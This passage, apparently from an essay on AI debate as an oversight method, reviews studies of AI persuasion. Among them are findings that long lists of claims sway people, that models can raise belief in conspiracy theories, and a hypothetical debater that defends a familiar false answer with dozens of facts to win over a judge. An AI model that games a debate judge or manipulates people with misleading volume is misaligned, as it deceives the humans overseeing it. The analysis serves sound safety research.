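These results count against the idea that the shortest case wins. But the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade with information, because that had worked best in earlier experiments. The study therefore can't show what a model would learn to do if it were rewarded only for persuading people. The critics trained by Kenton and colleagues did learn on their own to use length, though they were arguing about mathematics to an AI judge.

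The participants also heard only one side, and nobody told them which of the 37 claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, fast messages may have given people less chance to think of counterarguments, which an opponent is supposed to provide in a debate.

As with the Gish gallop, making many claims is risky if the opponent can win by refuting just one. If each claim has an independent 10% chance of being false, a persuader who makes 12 claims has a 72% chance of making at least one false claim, and one who makes 37 has a 98% chance. But the judge has to enforce the rule, and Irving and colleagues worried that a judge who had heard one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point might keep believing the first after the opponent had refuted the second.

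Whether an opponent could counter the effect of so many claims depends on why they persuade people, which Hackenburg and colleagues can't say. People may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, in which case an opponent could respond by showing that several are false. Or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. The opponent would then have to guess which of the 37 it was.

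The effects also faded. At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. This does little to protect a debate judge, who gives a verdict at the end of the conversation.

Systems rewarded for winning could also combine the two strategies by choosing a short, popular answer and defending it at length. For example, a debater could say that rent control ends housing shortages, then list three dozen facts about landlords, vacancies and evictions, many of them true. The judge would get a familiar conclusion along with the detail that seems to persuade people. The honest debater would have far more to answer, though their explanation would no longer look long by comparison.

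Research on conspiracy theories comes closer to this case, because the false explanations are ones people already find tempting. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that when people talked with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they believed, their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The model persuaded them with long, specific answers to the evidence they gave, which suggests that a detailed true account can beat a familiar false one.

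Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI models can also persuade people in the other direction. In a later study, Costello and others had a model argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Arguing for a theory raised belief about as much as arguing against it lowered belief, so the truth had no clear advantage when only one side spoke. The false case became much weaker when the researchers told the model to use only accurate information. A second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the new beliefs, but the model that had argued for the conspiracy could not reply.
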